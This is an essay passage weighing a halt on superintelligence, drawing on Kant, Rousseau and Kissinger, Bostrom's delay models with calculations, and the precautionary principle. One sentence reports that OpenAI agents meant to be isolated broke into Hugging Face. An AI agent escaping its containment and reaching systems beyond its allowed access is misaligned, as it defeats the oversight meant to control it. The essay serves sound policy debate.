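Modern critics argue more plausibly that a small halt makes people hostile to technology in general. A 2023 Bloomberg editorial, republished by ITPro Today as *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation*, said that a six-month pause would do little harm by itself but would probably grow into "a more generalized opposition to progress". The Daily Beast cites half a century of opposition to nuclear power, which left countries burning more fossil fuel, and fears about biotechnology that made malnutrition worse.

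These are serious losses, and they show that fear can outlast the evidence for it. But the damage stayed mostly within the industries people feared. Physicists and geneticists kept making discoveries, and the same countries built the internet.

*Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, reports some agreement on what a pause would cover. Governments would ban only "frontier" models, for example those that took more computation than GPT-4. Smaller models and new uses could continue, perhaps under a regulator like the FDA. If governments froze AI at its December 2026 level on those terms, scientists would still have systems that can help with mathematics and programming, and would probably need years to discover all their uses.

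General stagnation is much more likely if the halt never ends. Human Progress quotes Deutsch's answer to Bostrom's urn, that every white ball people draw "reduces the number of black balls in the jar", because useful knowledge makes some deadly inventions survivable. A society that stopped research permanently would lose that protection for good. In a twenty-year pause in AI research, it would lose only the protection it would have gained from AI in those years, and could continue research in other fields.

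### Rousseau, Kant and free inquiry

Enlightenment thinkers disagreed about whether knowledge should keep growing. In 1750 Jean-Jacques Rousseau won a prize from the Academy of Dijon for his *Discourse on the Sciences and Arts*, which argued that people had become more corrupt as their knowledge advanced. Nature had tried to protect people from knowledge, he wrote, as a mother takes a dangerous weapon from her child. He also deplored the harm done by printing and told how the Turks had destroyed their new press and thrown its parts down a well. The story was untrue, but the Ottoman press was already a legend in this argument more than 270 years before LeCun used it for the other side.

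Rousseau, the eighteenth century's most famous critic of science, made the new dark age objection himself. When critics attacked his essay, he replied in 1751 that burning the libraries and closing the universities would only plunge Europe back into barbarism, without improving morals. His complaint also differed from the modern one. He thought learning made people vain, idle and soft, while people who want to ban superintelligence can admire every other science and usually do.

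The best philosophical argument against a permanent halt comes from Immanuel Kant's *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). Kant asked whether clergymen could bind themselves and their successors by oath to a fixed creed, and answered that such a contract would be void even if parliaments and peace treaties confirmed it. He thought that no age may prevent the next from enlarging its knowledge and correcting its errors. Doing so would be a crime against human nature, he argued, because people are meant to make this kind of progress.

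Kant's rule condemns a ban that nobody may ever question or repeal. It doesn't condemn every halt, because in the same passage he allowed a provisional arrangement for a short, fixed time while people looked for a better law, so long as they could criticize it in print. He was also defending the freedom to argue in public, which doesn't include the freedom to act on those arguments. In his example, an army officer may publish objections to an order but has to carry it out. A government could therefore forbid a training run without breaking Kant's rule, if it let everyone say that the ban was a mistake and eventually lifted or replaced it.

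The Sanders–Casar ban is permanent in name, but a later Congress could repeal it. MIRI's draft treaty does worse by Kant's standard because it limits publishing and teaching. Its defenders can reply that Kant was thinking of sermons and pamphlets, which do harm only by persuading people, while a paper that explains how to train a dangerous AI on a few chips is more like a weapon design. That is a fair reason to restrict working instructions, but a much weaker one to restrict general theory or evidence that the danger is smaller than the treaty assumes.

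### Whether the fear is superstition

LeCun has called people who predict an AI catastrophe "apocalyptic cults". François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought people who expect AI to bring paradise were their counterpart. He says in The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* that he heard from people on both sides who had stopped saving for retirement, some because they expected to be dead and others because they expected abundance.

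In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Ronald Bailey (2023) argues against a pause by pointing to the record of earlier prophets of doom, such as the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who said that humanity "may well become extinct before the end of the century". Failed forecasts of famine or exhausted resources are good reasons to distrust similar forecasts. Extinction forecasts are different because nobody would be left to record a correct one, so every one on record has either failed or is still open. Russell also said only that extinction might well happen, and humanity could have survived the Cold War partly by luck.

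We can't tell whether a belief is false from cult-like behaviour among some of its believers. Who holds the belief and why matters more. Hunt notes that AI pioneers and Nobel Prize winners support a prohibition on superintelligence, and that Britain's AI Security Institute warned in December 2025 of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Hinton, whose work helped to make modern AI possible, as saying that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. It is hard to describe these people as enemies of science, or as afraid of AI out of ignorance, though scientists can be wrong and a list of signatures proves nothing about AI.

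Some critics instead accuse the companies of inventing the danger. The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* reported that when the heads of the largest US AI firms backed a slowdown in September 2026, one entrepreneur called the warnings a way to "buy the safety premium" before a stock market listing. LeCun says something similar about Amodei. Whether or not this is true, it isn't a charge of superstition, since people who exaggerate a danger for profit don't believe in it.

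People in the Enlightenment also limited dangerous practices for good reasons. Eighteenth-century doctors could protect people from smallpox by deliberately giving them a mild case, but the procedure killed a few patients and could spread the disease to their neighbours. In 1760 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated that it would add about three years to the average life, even if it killed one patient in 200. In 1763 the high court in Paris banned it inside the city and asked the university's doctors and theologians for their opinion. Voltaire ridiculed the court, and the ban probably led to deaths. But the judges were responding to a real danger to other people, and both sides could argue about it with evidence.

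Ng accepts a limit of this kind. He told LeCun that the 1975 guidelines on recombinant DNA were a good idea, because researchers might have created a disease that nobody could contain. He rejected the comparison with AI because governments can make companies shut down their servers, and because he thought an AI that escaped and outsmarted everyone was implausible "for decades or maybe centuries". Three years later, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents broke into Hugging Face. They were a long way from taking over the world, but Ng's estimate of centuries now looks much too confident. Ng and the campaigners disagree about how dangerous AI is, and neither side has to reject reason to hold its view.

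### Who would decide what people may learn

The fear of censors is the best-supported part of the objection. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* objects to a government moratorium partly because companies and universities have a right to decide whether to work on AI and at what pace. It is implausible that this right is absolute, since no university may decide for itself to keep smallpox virus. But somebody has to enforce a halt, and officials with that power may use it for other purposes.

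The American restrictions that LeCun criticized in June 2026 are a good example. No campaign for a halt was in charge of the government that imposed them. Trump has called guard-rails on AI a "SICK conspiracy", according to The Week. His administration nevertheless controlled who could use two of the most capable models in the world, and most of the people it shut out had done nothing wrong. A new agency with the power to define superintelligence could make similar choices, and would have a frightening reason to give for all of them. (Some critics go further and fear a world state.)

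Some ways of halting research carry a greater risk of censorship than others. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre doesn't need to read what researchers write. But an office that decides which papers are too dangerous to publish has to read them, and it can hide its own mistakes by banning the papers that reveal them. The Church's licensing system worked this way. So people who want to halt AI without creating censors have good reason to prefer limits on hardware and training, even though better methods would gradually weaken those limits.

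The companies that build AI could gain a similar power if nobody halts them. LeCun expects AI assistants to control most of what people read and hear, and he warned at VivaTech that democracy would be "in big trouble" if only a few companies supplied them. He wants many open models rather than a halt, but he worries that people could lose their intellectual freedom to AI itself.

### Kissinger's reversal

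Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, took this worry further in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 article in The Atlantic. He also started from the printing press, which he thought had allowed the search for evidence to replace religious doctrine. In his account, the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas that a new technology then spread. He argued that AI has reversed this order, because it is "a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy".

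Kissinger was impressed by programs that had taught themselves to play chess and the board game Go better than any human. He feared that AI would reach correct answers in ways it could not explain, and that people would come to act on its conclusions without understanding them. He compared these people to the Incas when the Spanish arrived, facing something incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring. Machines would go on producing scientific results, but people would no longer reason their way to the truth. This is much the same dark age that Bridle described in the same year.

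Kant had begun his essay with the related complaint that people remain immature because it is comfortable to let a book think for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet. A person who lets an AI do all three is in the same position. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned in November 2026 against a "handover" of society to AI. Such a handover would extend that immaturity to governments.

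So far the evidence is mixed. Mathematics supports the optimists, because people can check each step of an AI's proof and learn from it. But nobody can yet check the AI itself in the same way, and in many other subjects an AI's advice comes with nothing as clear as a proof. Kissinger wanted AI developers to think about these questions and the US government to appoint a commission of eminent thinkers. He didn't ask for a halt, and neither step would have slowed the research. But if he was right about the danger, a pause in which people learned to understand the AIs they had would serve the Enlightenment better than building a more powerful one that they could only obey.

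## What a delay costs, and for whom

Andreessen says that people will die if AI is slowed, and we can roughly estimate how many. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a six-month pause would result in about 31 million additional deaths, more than the First World War caused. If it killed everyone instead, more than 8 billion people would die. So a delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction enough to outweigh the deaths in the meantime.

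Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to work out how long a delay would be justified. He objects to comparing AI with Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die even if AI is never built. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can either risk an operation or decline it and expect to live several more months.

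Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means that he counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the good of people who might come to exist. He leaves that view for later work, and the choice between the two greatly affects the answer.

### The 97% threshold

In the simplest version of the problem, people launch superintelligence either today or never. Bostrom assumes that without it, people now alive would live another 40 years on average. He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

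Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching gives them 40. Launching gives them more if

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

At a 95% risk of extinction, for example, the average would still be 70 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

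The general formula also allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly risk of death (the hazard) before the launch and *m*₁ the hazard after a successful one. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. When the hazard is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by the hazard, so life without superintelligence is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ and life after a successful launch is worth *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better for people now alive if

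*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after the launch were twice as good but only 20 years longer, the threshold would rise from 33% to 67%.

This all assumes that superintelligence will give people these benefits if it doesn't kill them. Suppose instead that a safe launch has a 10% chance of giving them 1,400 years and otherwise changes nothing. The average life after a safe launch is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the threshold is still 77%. If the chance is only 1%, the threshold is 25%.

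That is hard to believe, since few people would accept a one-in-four risk of extinction for a one-in-a-hundred chance of a cure for ageing. The problem is that a gain of 1,400 years outweighs almost anything, even when it is very unlikely. More accused Joy of arguing like Pascal, but here the Pascalian reasoning favours going ahead.

### How long to wait

In reality people could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's next model, people face a hazard of 2.5% a year (1/40) until the launch, and the risk that the launch kills everyone falls by a fixed percentage each year. The best date is the one that gives people now alive the most years on average. These are some of his results:

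| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 15.5 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.8 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 2 years |

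(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong noticed the mistake, and Bostrom's own formula confirms it.)

Most of the waits are short. If safety research is fast, it soon removes most of the risk. If research doesn't lower the risk at all, waiting is useless, and people should never launch if that risk is 99%. Waits of decades make sense only when the risk is very high and research lowers it slowly.

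A simplified calculation, which is not Bostrom's own, shows where these waits come from. It ignores the years people live before the launch, which are few compared with 1,400, so only a person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch matters. Let *P* be the current risk of extinction from launching, *r* the rate at which that risk falls, and *m* the hazard people face while they wait.

Another year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by *r* × *P*. It also means that a fraction *m* of people die before the launch. A launch would have saved those people only if it had succeeded, so the loss is *m* × (1 − *P*). The best time to launch is when the gain has fallen to the size of the loss:

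*r* × *P* = *m* × (1 − *P*), so *P* = *m*/(*m* + *r*).

Suppose the risk that launching kills everyone starts at 50%, *r* is 10% a year and *m* is 2.5%. People should launch when that risk has fallen to 2.5/12.5, which is still 20%. This takes ln(50/20)/0.1 years, or about 9 years, close to Bostrom's 9.4. Another year of research would then lower the risk by 2 percentage points, but the deaths during that year would cancel out the benefit.

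However, the 2.5% hazard is too high for the near future. The 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.76% of the world's population. The average person may well have 40 years left, but about half of the people alive today are under 31, and most of those will die many decades from now. Bostrom's constant hazard places many of their deaths too early, and so overstates the harm of waiting. With a hazard of 0.76%, the formula gives a wait of almost 20 years instead of 9. The right answer is a few years less than 20, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

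### Distant years and diminishing returns

In the models so far, a year of life in the 31st century has the same weight as one next year. Bostrom also tries discounting, which gives later years less weight simply because they are later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. In the choice between launching now and never launching, this lowers the threshold for launching from 97% to about 44%. If superintelligence has only a 10% chance of providing the long lives, discounting lowers the threshold from 77% to about 7%.

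Discounting also lengthens many of the waits. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, it changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. So the most alarming results depend on giving full weight to centuries beyond any human lifespan so far. Many philosophers would give them full weight, because they think a happy year is just as happy if it comes later. But that argument applies equally to other people's distant futures, so it is awkward to apply it only to one's own.

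If life after the launch would be much better, discounting can instead favor launching earlier, because impatient people want the better life sooner. With the 3% discount rate and a 50% risk that falls 10% a year, Bostrom's wait is 11.3 years if life stays as good as it is now and 6.7 years if it becomes twice as good.

He then considers the possibility that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. He notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die on the spot. Based on health economics studies, he assumes that the value of a life grows as its length to the power 0.74, after adjusting for discounting and quality. Doubling the length then multiplies the value by 1.67 instead of 2. With this assumption, the wait in the example becomes 8.4 years, and people launch at a 21% risk of extinction.

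People with these preferences would narrowly refuse the coin toss. If they ignored discounting, they would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death for a chance to live twice as long. Most people are surely more cautious than that about their own lives, and even more cautious about everyone else's.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom advises people to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly towards AI that is capable enough, then pausing briefly before they put it into full use. He argues that researchers could learn more from the finished system than from its predecessors, and could use its help.

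In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away, and safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. With the system, researchers lower the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year. After that, progress slows again. If the risk starts at 50%, the five years of early research lower it to about 39%, while 16 months of research with the finished system would lower it from 50% to about 26%. If people could choose both dates, they would do best in this scenario to build the system immediately and pause for those 16 months.

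This result follows from the rates Bostrom chose, and nobody knows the real ones. Belrose made a similar case for learning from advanced systems. But Britain's AI Security Institute has found that newer models are harder to monitor, and if that continues, researchers may learn less from the finished system than Bostrom expects. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use its lead to take extra precautions, but he admits that any lead is now "a small number of months". A company that paused for 16 months would lose its lead, so the plan needs either cooperation between rivals or a government that can impose a pause just when the system is most valuable.

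Bostrom would also let the results of safety tests affect the launch date. In one version of his model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and people keep testing it as they make it safer. If it passes, they launch early, and if it keeps failing, they wait. In two of his scenarios, the system already exists. In the first, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In the second, where later safety research is faster, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15% to 17%. By the model's measure, people gain from testing in both, but only by 3 or 4%, partly because a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone still passes the imagined tests 80% of the time.

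He doesn't claim that the models settle policy. He lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, a pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered.

### Existing people and future people

Bostrom's best-known earlier paper on delay, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), came close to the opposite conclusion because it took the impersonal view. He estimated that nearby galaxies contain about 10¹³ stars and that each star could support 10 billion people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling space loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

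Bostrom took this as a reason to put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay loses only a billionth of it, whereas one percentage point of existential risk puts a hundredth of it, or 10 million years, at stake. He therefore concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

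The 2026 paper is less of a reversal than it seems. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view should care about speed as well as safety, since people alive now can benefit only if they live long enough.

The figure of 10 million years also depends on the delay itself being safe. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from causes other than AI, such as engineered diseases. That is about 10% a century, close to what Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) imply. A ten-year delay would then add about one percentage point of risk, as much as it was supposed to remove.

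If only extinction matters, *m* in the simplified formula is 0.1% instead of 2.5%. With *r* still at 10%, the formula then implies that people should launch when the risk has fallen to 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes about 39 years.

The impersonal view therefore adds 30 years to the 9-year wait. At the present death rate, about 1.9 billion people would die in those 30 years. The risk of extinction at launch would fall from 20% to 1%, which for a population of 8 billion means about 1.5 billion fewer expected deaths. Since an early launch would be expected to kill a fifth of the 1.9 billion anyway, the longer wait saves roughly as many people alive today as it loses. If future generations also count, the longer wait is clearly better.

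Even so, the impersonal view doesn't rule out every gamble. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk of deploying superintelligence against the dangers it could remove, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole. In the simplified formula, if safety research is slow and lowers the risk by only 3% a year, people should launch once the risk is down to about 3%.

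Binder also worried that selfish people would accept more risk than humanity should. If so, sharing a technique that makes AI somewhat safer could backfire by persuading a reckless developer to launch its AI. According to *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with other risks, and to increase it otherwise.

Philosophers have argued over the two views for decades without settling the matter. Jan Narveson made a well-known case for the person-affecting side in the 1970s. He thought that we have a moral duty to make people happy but no duty to create more happy people, and that we don't wrong a possible child by not conceiving it.

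But Derek Parfit pointed out that big policies also change who is born. If a country uses up its resources, people will lead different lives, meet different partners and have different children. Two centuries later, the country's impoverished citizens couldn't complain that the policy had made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. The policy still seems wrong, which is hard to explain if only existing people count.

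A different problem with the impersonal view is that future people can outnumber present people so heavily that present people hardly matter. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times a million lives. Haggstrom wrote in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking that literally. He now feels the same about the 2026 paper, for nearly the opposite reason.

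Most people probably care about both present people and future generations, and it doesn't take much concern for the future to change the answer. The LessWrong reader who found the mistake in the table calculated what would happen if present people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's best wait is 8 months, which gives people an average of 1,120 years. If they accepted 1,008 years instead, they could wait 11 years, and the risk of extinction would be about 6% rather than about 19%. That seems very worthwhile, even for someone who cares much more about the living than about the unborn.

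### Jones's model and the time of perils

A delay could mean forgoing economic growth as well as longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept for this growth. In his simplest model, a society decides how many years to run an AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Switching the AI off ends both the growth and the danger, and people keep what they have gained.

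One more year with the AI raises consumption by a tenth but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. The society should therefore stop once a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year. Jones starts this ratio at six, which roughly fits American estimates. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money.

How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, the society should run the AI for 40 years. People end up about 55 times richer if they survive, and there is a 33% chance that they don't. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have faced a total risk of about 4%. Economists can't say with any confidence which assumption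 is closer to the truth, so two people who agree completely about AI could still disagree about how long to run it.

Jones also considers an AI that lowers death rates. According to Bostrom's summary of the paper, this greatly increases the risk people should accept. A rich person may have little use for a second house but would still like another ten years, so longer life is a much stronger reason to take the risk than more money.

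The same economics can support faster growth on grounds of safety. Jones had argued earlier that safety is a luxury good, meaning people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) applied this to extinction and suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might raise the danger for a while but end this period sooner.

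Suppose the time of perils lasts 100 years and carries a 0.2% risk of extinction each year. The total risk is about 18%. If faster growth shortened the period to 50 years but raised the yearly risk to 0.3%, the total would be about 14%.

The time of perils argument for hurrying works if the danger builds up with each year that passes, as it does in a standoff between nuclear powers. If the danger comes from each new invention, as in Bostrom's urn, hurrying avoids none of it. Superintelligence looks much more like this second kind of danger, so the argument supports growth in general better than it supports building superintelligence quickly.

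Rich societies also probably won't spend enough on protection against extinction. A country gets most of the benefit of spending more on its own hospitals but only a small share of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe, so even as it gets richer, it has a reason to let others pay for prevention.

### The old, the young and the poor

Individuals differ widely from the average. Someone expected to live 10 more years has a roughly 10% chance of dying each year. Under the simplified formula, that person should want to launch at once if the risk of extinction is 50% or less. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country is very unlikely to die in the next two decades. With the same 50% risk, falling by 10% a year, she should want to wait until her late forties.

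That is a wait of nearly 30 years, and she could prefer it without caring about future generations. So the short waits in Bostrom's paper come partly from counting only existing people and partly from averaging the interests of young and old.

Bostrom writes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch. Some philosophers, known as prioritarians, would give extra weight to the interests of the badly off, and Bostrom thinks this would shorten the ideal delay further.

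People disagree about whether the old are badly off, since they have few years left but have already lived many. Bostrom rejects the idea that the years they have had weaken their claim to more life. He considers a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he finds it implausible that the 10-year-old deserves it more.

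Bostrom also considers the view that 70 years or so make a full life, and that living much longer adds little. On that view, an early launch would endanger the young to give the old something they hardly need, and the best delay would be considerably longer. He replies that old age is unattractive now because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, most old people want to live. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

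The argument about poverty is weaker, because it assumes that poor people would get the treatments. Effective combinations of HIV drugs came into use in rich countries in 1996, but most Africans who needed them still didn't have them ten years later. If something similar happened with a cure for ageing, the world's poor would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else but might wait a long time for the benefit. Superintelligence might make the treatments very cheap, or its owners might see no reason to share them.

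### Consent, children and the survival of humanity

A heart patient can refuse the operation, but Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. He says that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity, because that would amount to a ban. He also doubts that most people have the preferences assumed in the models. He expects that an average person would find it bizarre to be asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000.

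In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to a similar complaint from Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher. He said that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the risks, and that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't give a company the right to act on the paper's analysis. The people who run AI companies are like a surgeon who wants to operate on 8 billion patients at once, many of whom feel well and have refused the operation.

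A ban would also bind people who never agreed to it, including dying people who might gladly take the risk. But a ban, unlike a fatal launch, can be reversed.

Kulveit also said that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom argues in his paper that family concerns roughly cancel out, because old people may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want a faster launch for their parents' sake. That may be right about relatives who are already alive, but it leaves out the wish that humanity should go on, and no similar wish favors a faster launch.

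Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pressed this point hardest. He called it "deeply sociopathic" to care only about people now alive, and said that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have bet everything on a tiny chance of immortality. The simple model supports his argument. If a medieval alchemist had offered an elixir with a 1% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, the model would have justified up to a 25% risk of extinction. Humanity would have had only about a 6% chance of surviving ten gambles at that risk.

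Bostrom answered that governments already spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, so a person-affecting view describes their behaviour better than an impersonal one. He also said he doesn't endorse the view as the whole truth, and that philosophers often work out what follows from one part of morality at a time.

Surveys give him some support. Stefan Schubert and colleagues found in 2019 that most people don't regard human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Many more did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. Extinction differs from such a disaster mainly in those consequences, so the second answer seems the better guide to what people value.

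### Who lives, who dies and what else could save them

A threshold based on average life expectancy is the same whether a launch would kill part of the population or might kill everyone. Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. On that reading, life expectancy would go up if a launch killed 96% of people and gave the other 4% their 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call this an atrocity. Yet a launch with a 96% chance of killing everybody has the same effect on life expectancy and is arguably worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

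When a reader put a similar case to Bostrom, he replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise. It was never meant to show that such a risk was acceptable, and it ignores how gains and losses are distributed. He also thought there might be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same. That reply is sensible, but it means nobody can argue for a launch from the 97% figure alone.

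The models also treat death as the worst possible result. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a small group might keep control of superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else forever. A lifespan of 1,400 years would make things worse for people trapped in such a world.

The numbers would change most if people could live much longer without superintelligence. One critic complained that Bostrom modelled eight scenarios for safety research but never estimated the chance that ordinary medicine would slow ageing in the next few decades. Bostrom did consider an example in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it.

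He told the critics that research on ageing had been slow so far, but that AI, perhaps even narrow AI, might speed it up before anyone built a full superintelligence. He also mentioned cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later doctors can revive them. He thought there was a decent chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, though almost nobody signs up. Progress in either field would let existing people wait longer for superintelligence. If people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, he wrote, even the person-affecting view would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace of AI development".

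## How much evidence of catastrophe is enough

Bostrom's models assume a risk that superintelligence will kill everyone, such as 5% or 50%, but nobody knows which figure is closest to the truth. People often appeal to the precautionary principle when they have to decide about a danger before they can measure it. The principle is a family of rules for acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. These range from rules that require very little to rules that would stop almost anything.

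### Weak and strong precaution

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, they may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at a conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

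The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the weak version of the principle a truism, because everyone takes precautions against dangers that are far from certain. People wear seat belts, for example. But he thinks it is worth stating, because in a survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans wanted no costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem.

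Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify making the risk public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. This is sensible if the evidence builds up before the harm does, but it would fail if the last safe moment to stop AI could pass unnoticed, as Yudkowsky fears.

The strictest version of the precautionary principle that Sunstein lists bans any activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk. Campaigners who want developers to prove that superintelligence is safe before they build it are asking for nearly the same thing.

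Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle lead "in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. A ban on advanced AI could cause deaths by delaying cures, so the strong version, applied consistently, would forbid the ban too. He thinks people miss this because they look at one danger at a time, feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. A machine takeover comes to mind more easily than a cancer drug arriving ten years late, partly because many more films depict it.

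The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the usual reply to the charge that precaution leads to paralysis, which is that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This answers the charge, but it requires somebody to compare the dangers, and the two sides in the AI debate disagree about how they compare.

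### Gardiner's narrower rule

Maximin is a way to compare dangers without knowing their probabilities. It means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, it is far too cautious. Suppose one option is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin means choosing the first option, because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. But if things had a 99% chance of going well, the first option would be worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9, so following maximin would mean giving up more than half the average value to avoid a 1% chance of getting 5 instead of 6.

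The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) limits maximin to cases that meet conditions he takes from John Rawls. People must lack reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face unacceptable outcomes if they reject the cautious option. In 2006 he also required that the outcomes be realistic, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Gardiner argued that climate change met the conditions. Some of the predicted outcomes were catastrophic, and nobody knew how likely an abrupt change was. The gains from ignoring the problem also looked small, because stabilizing emissions would cost only about 2% of world output. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that a loss of that size would delay the doubling of Americans' incomes from 2060 to 2062.

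*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's rule captures what people mean by precaution. It draws on the practices of navigators, which can't be ranked from weak to strong. A captain in fog, for example, might slow down, post a lookout or stay in port, and the best choice depends on the ship and the water. This is a good reason not to expect one rule to fit every danger, but Gardiner's conditions are still useful for AI because they show where the two sides disagree.

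### Whether an AI ban meets the conditions

**No reliable probabilities.** The case for a ban probably meets the condition that reliable probabilities are unavailable. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes a survey of thousands of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. The median researcher gave a 5–10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, depending on the question's wording, and the average was 15–20%. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is nearly certain with current methods, while many critics think it hardly worth considering. When informed people differ this much, it is hard to call any of their figures reliable.

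Someone who did trust a figure of 5% could still give the worst case extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for pessimism. People may be pessimistic because they can't assign precise probabilities, or because they think worse outcomes deserve more attention even when they know the odds.

The hardest of Gardiner's conditions for supporters of a ban to meet is that people care little about the gains they would give up. Few people would miss two years of economic growth, but a dying patient would certainly care about losing a cure for ageing. Campaigners can reply that specialized AI would provide many of the same benefits. If they are wrong, a permanent ban fails Gardiner's test.

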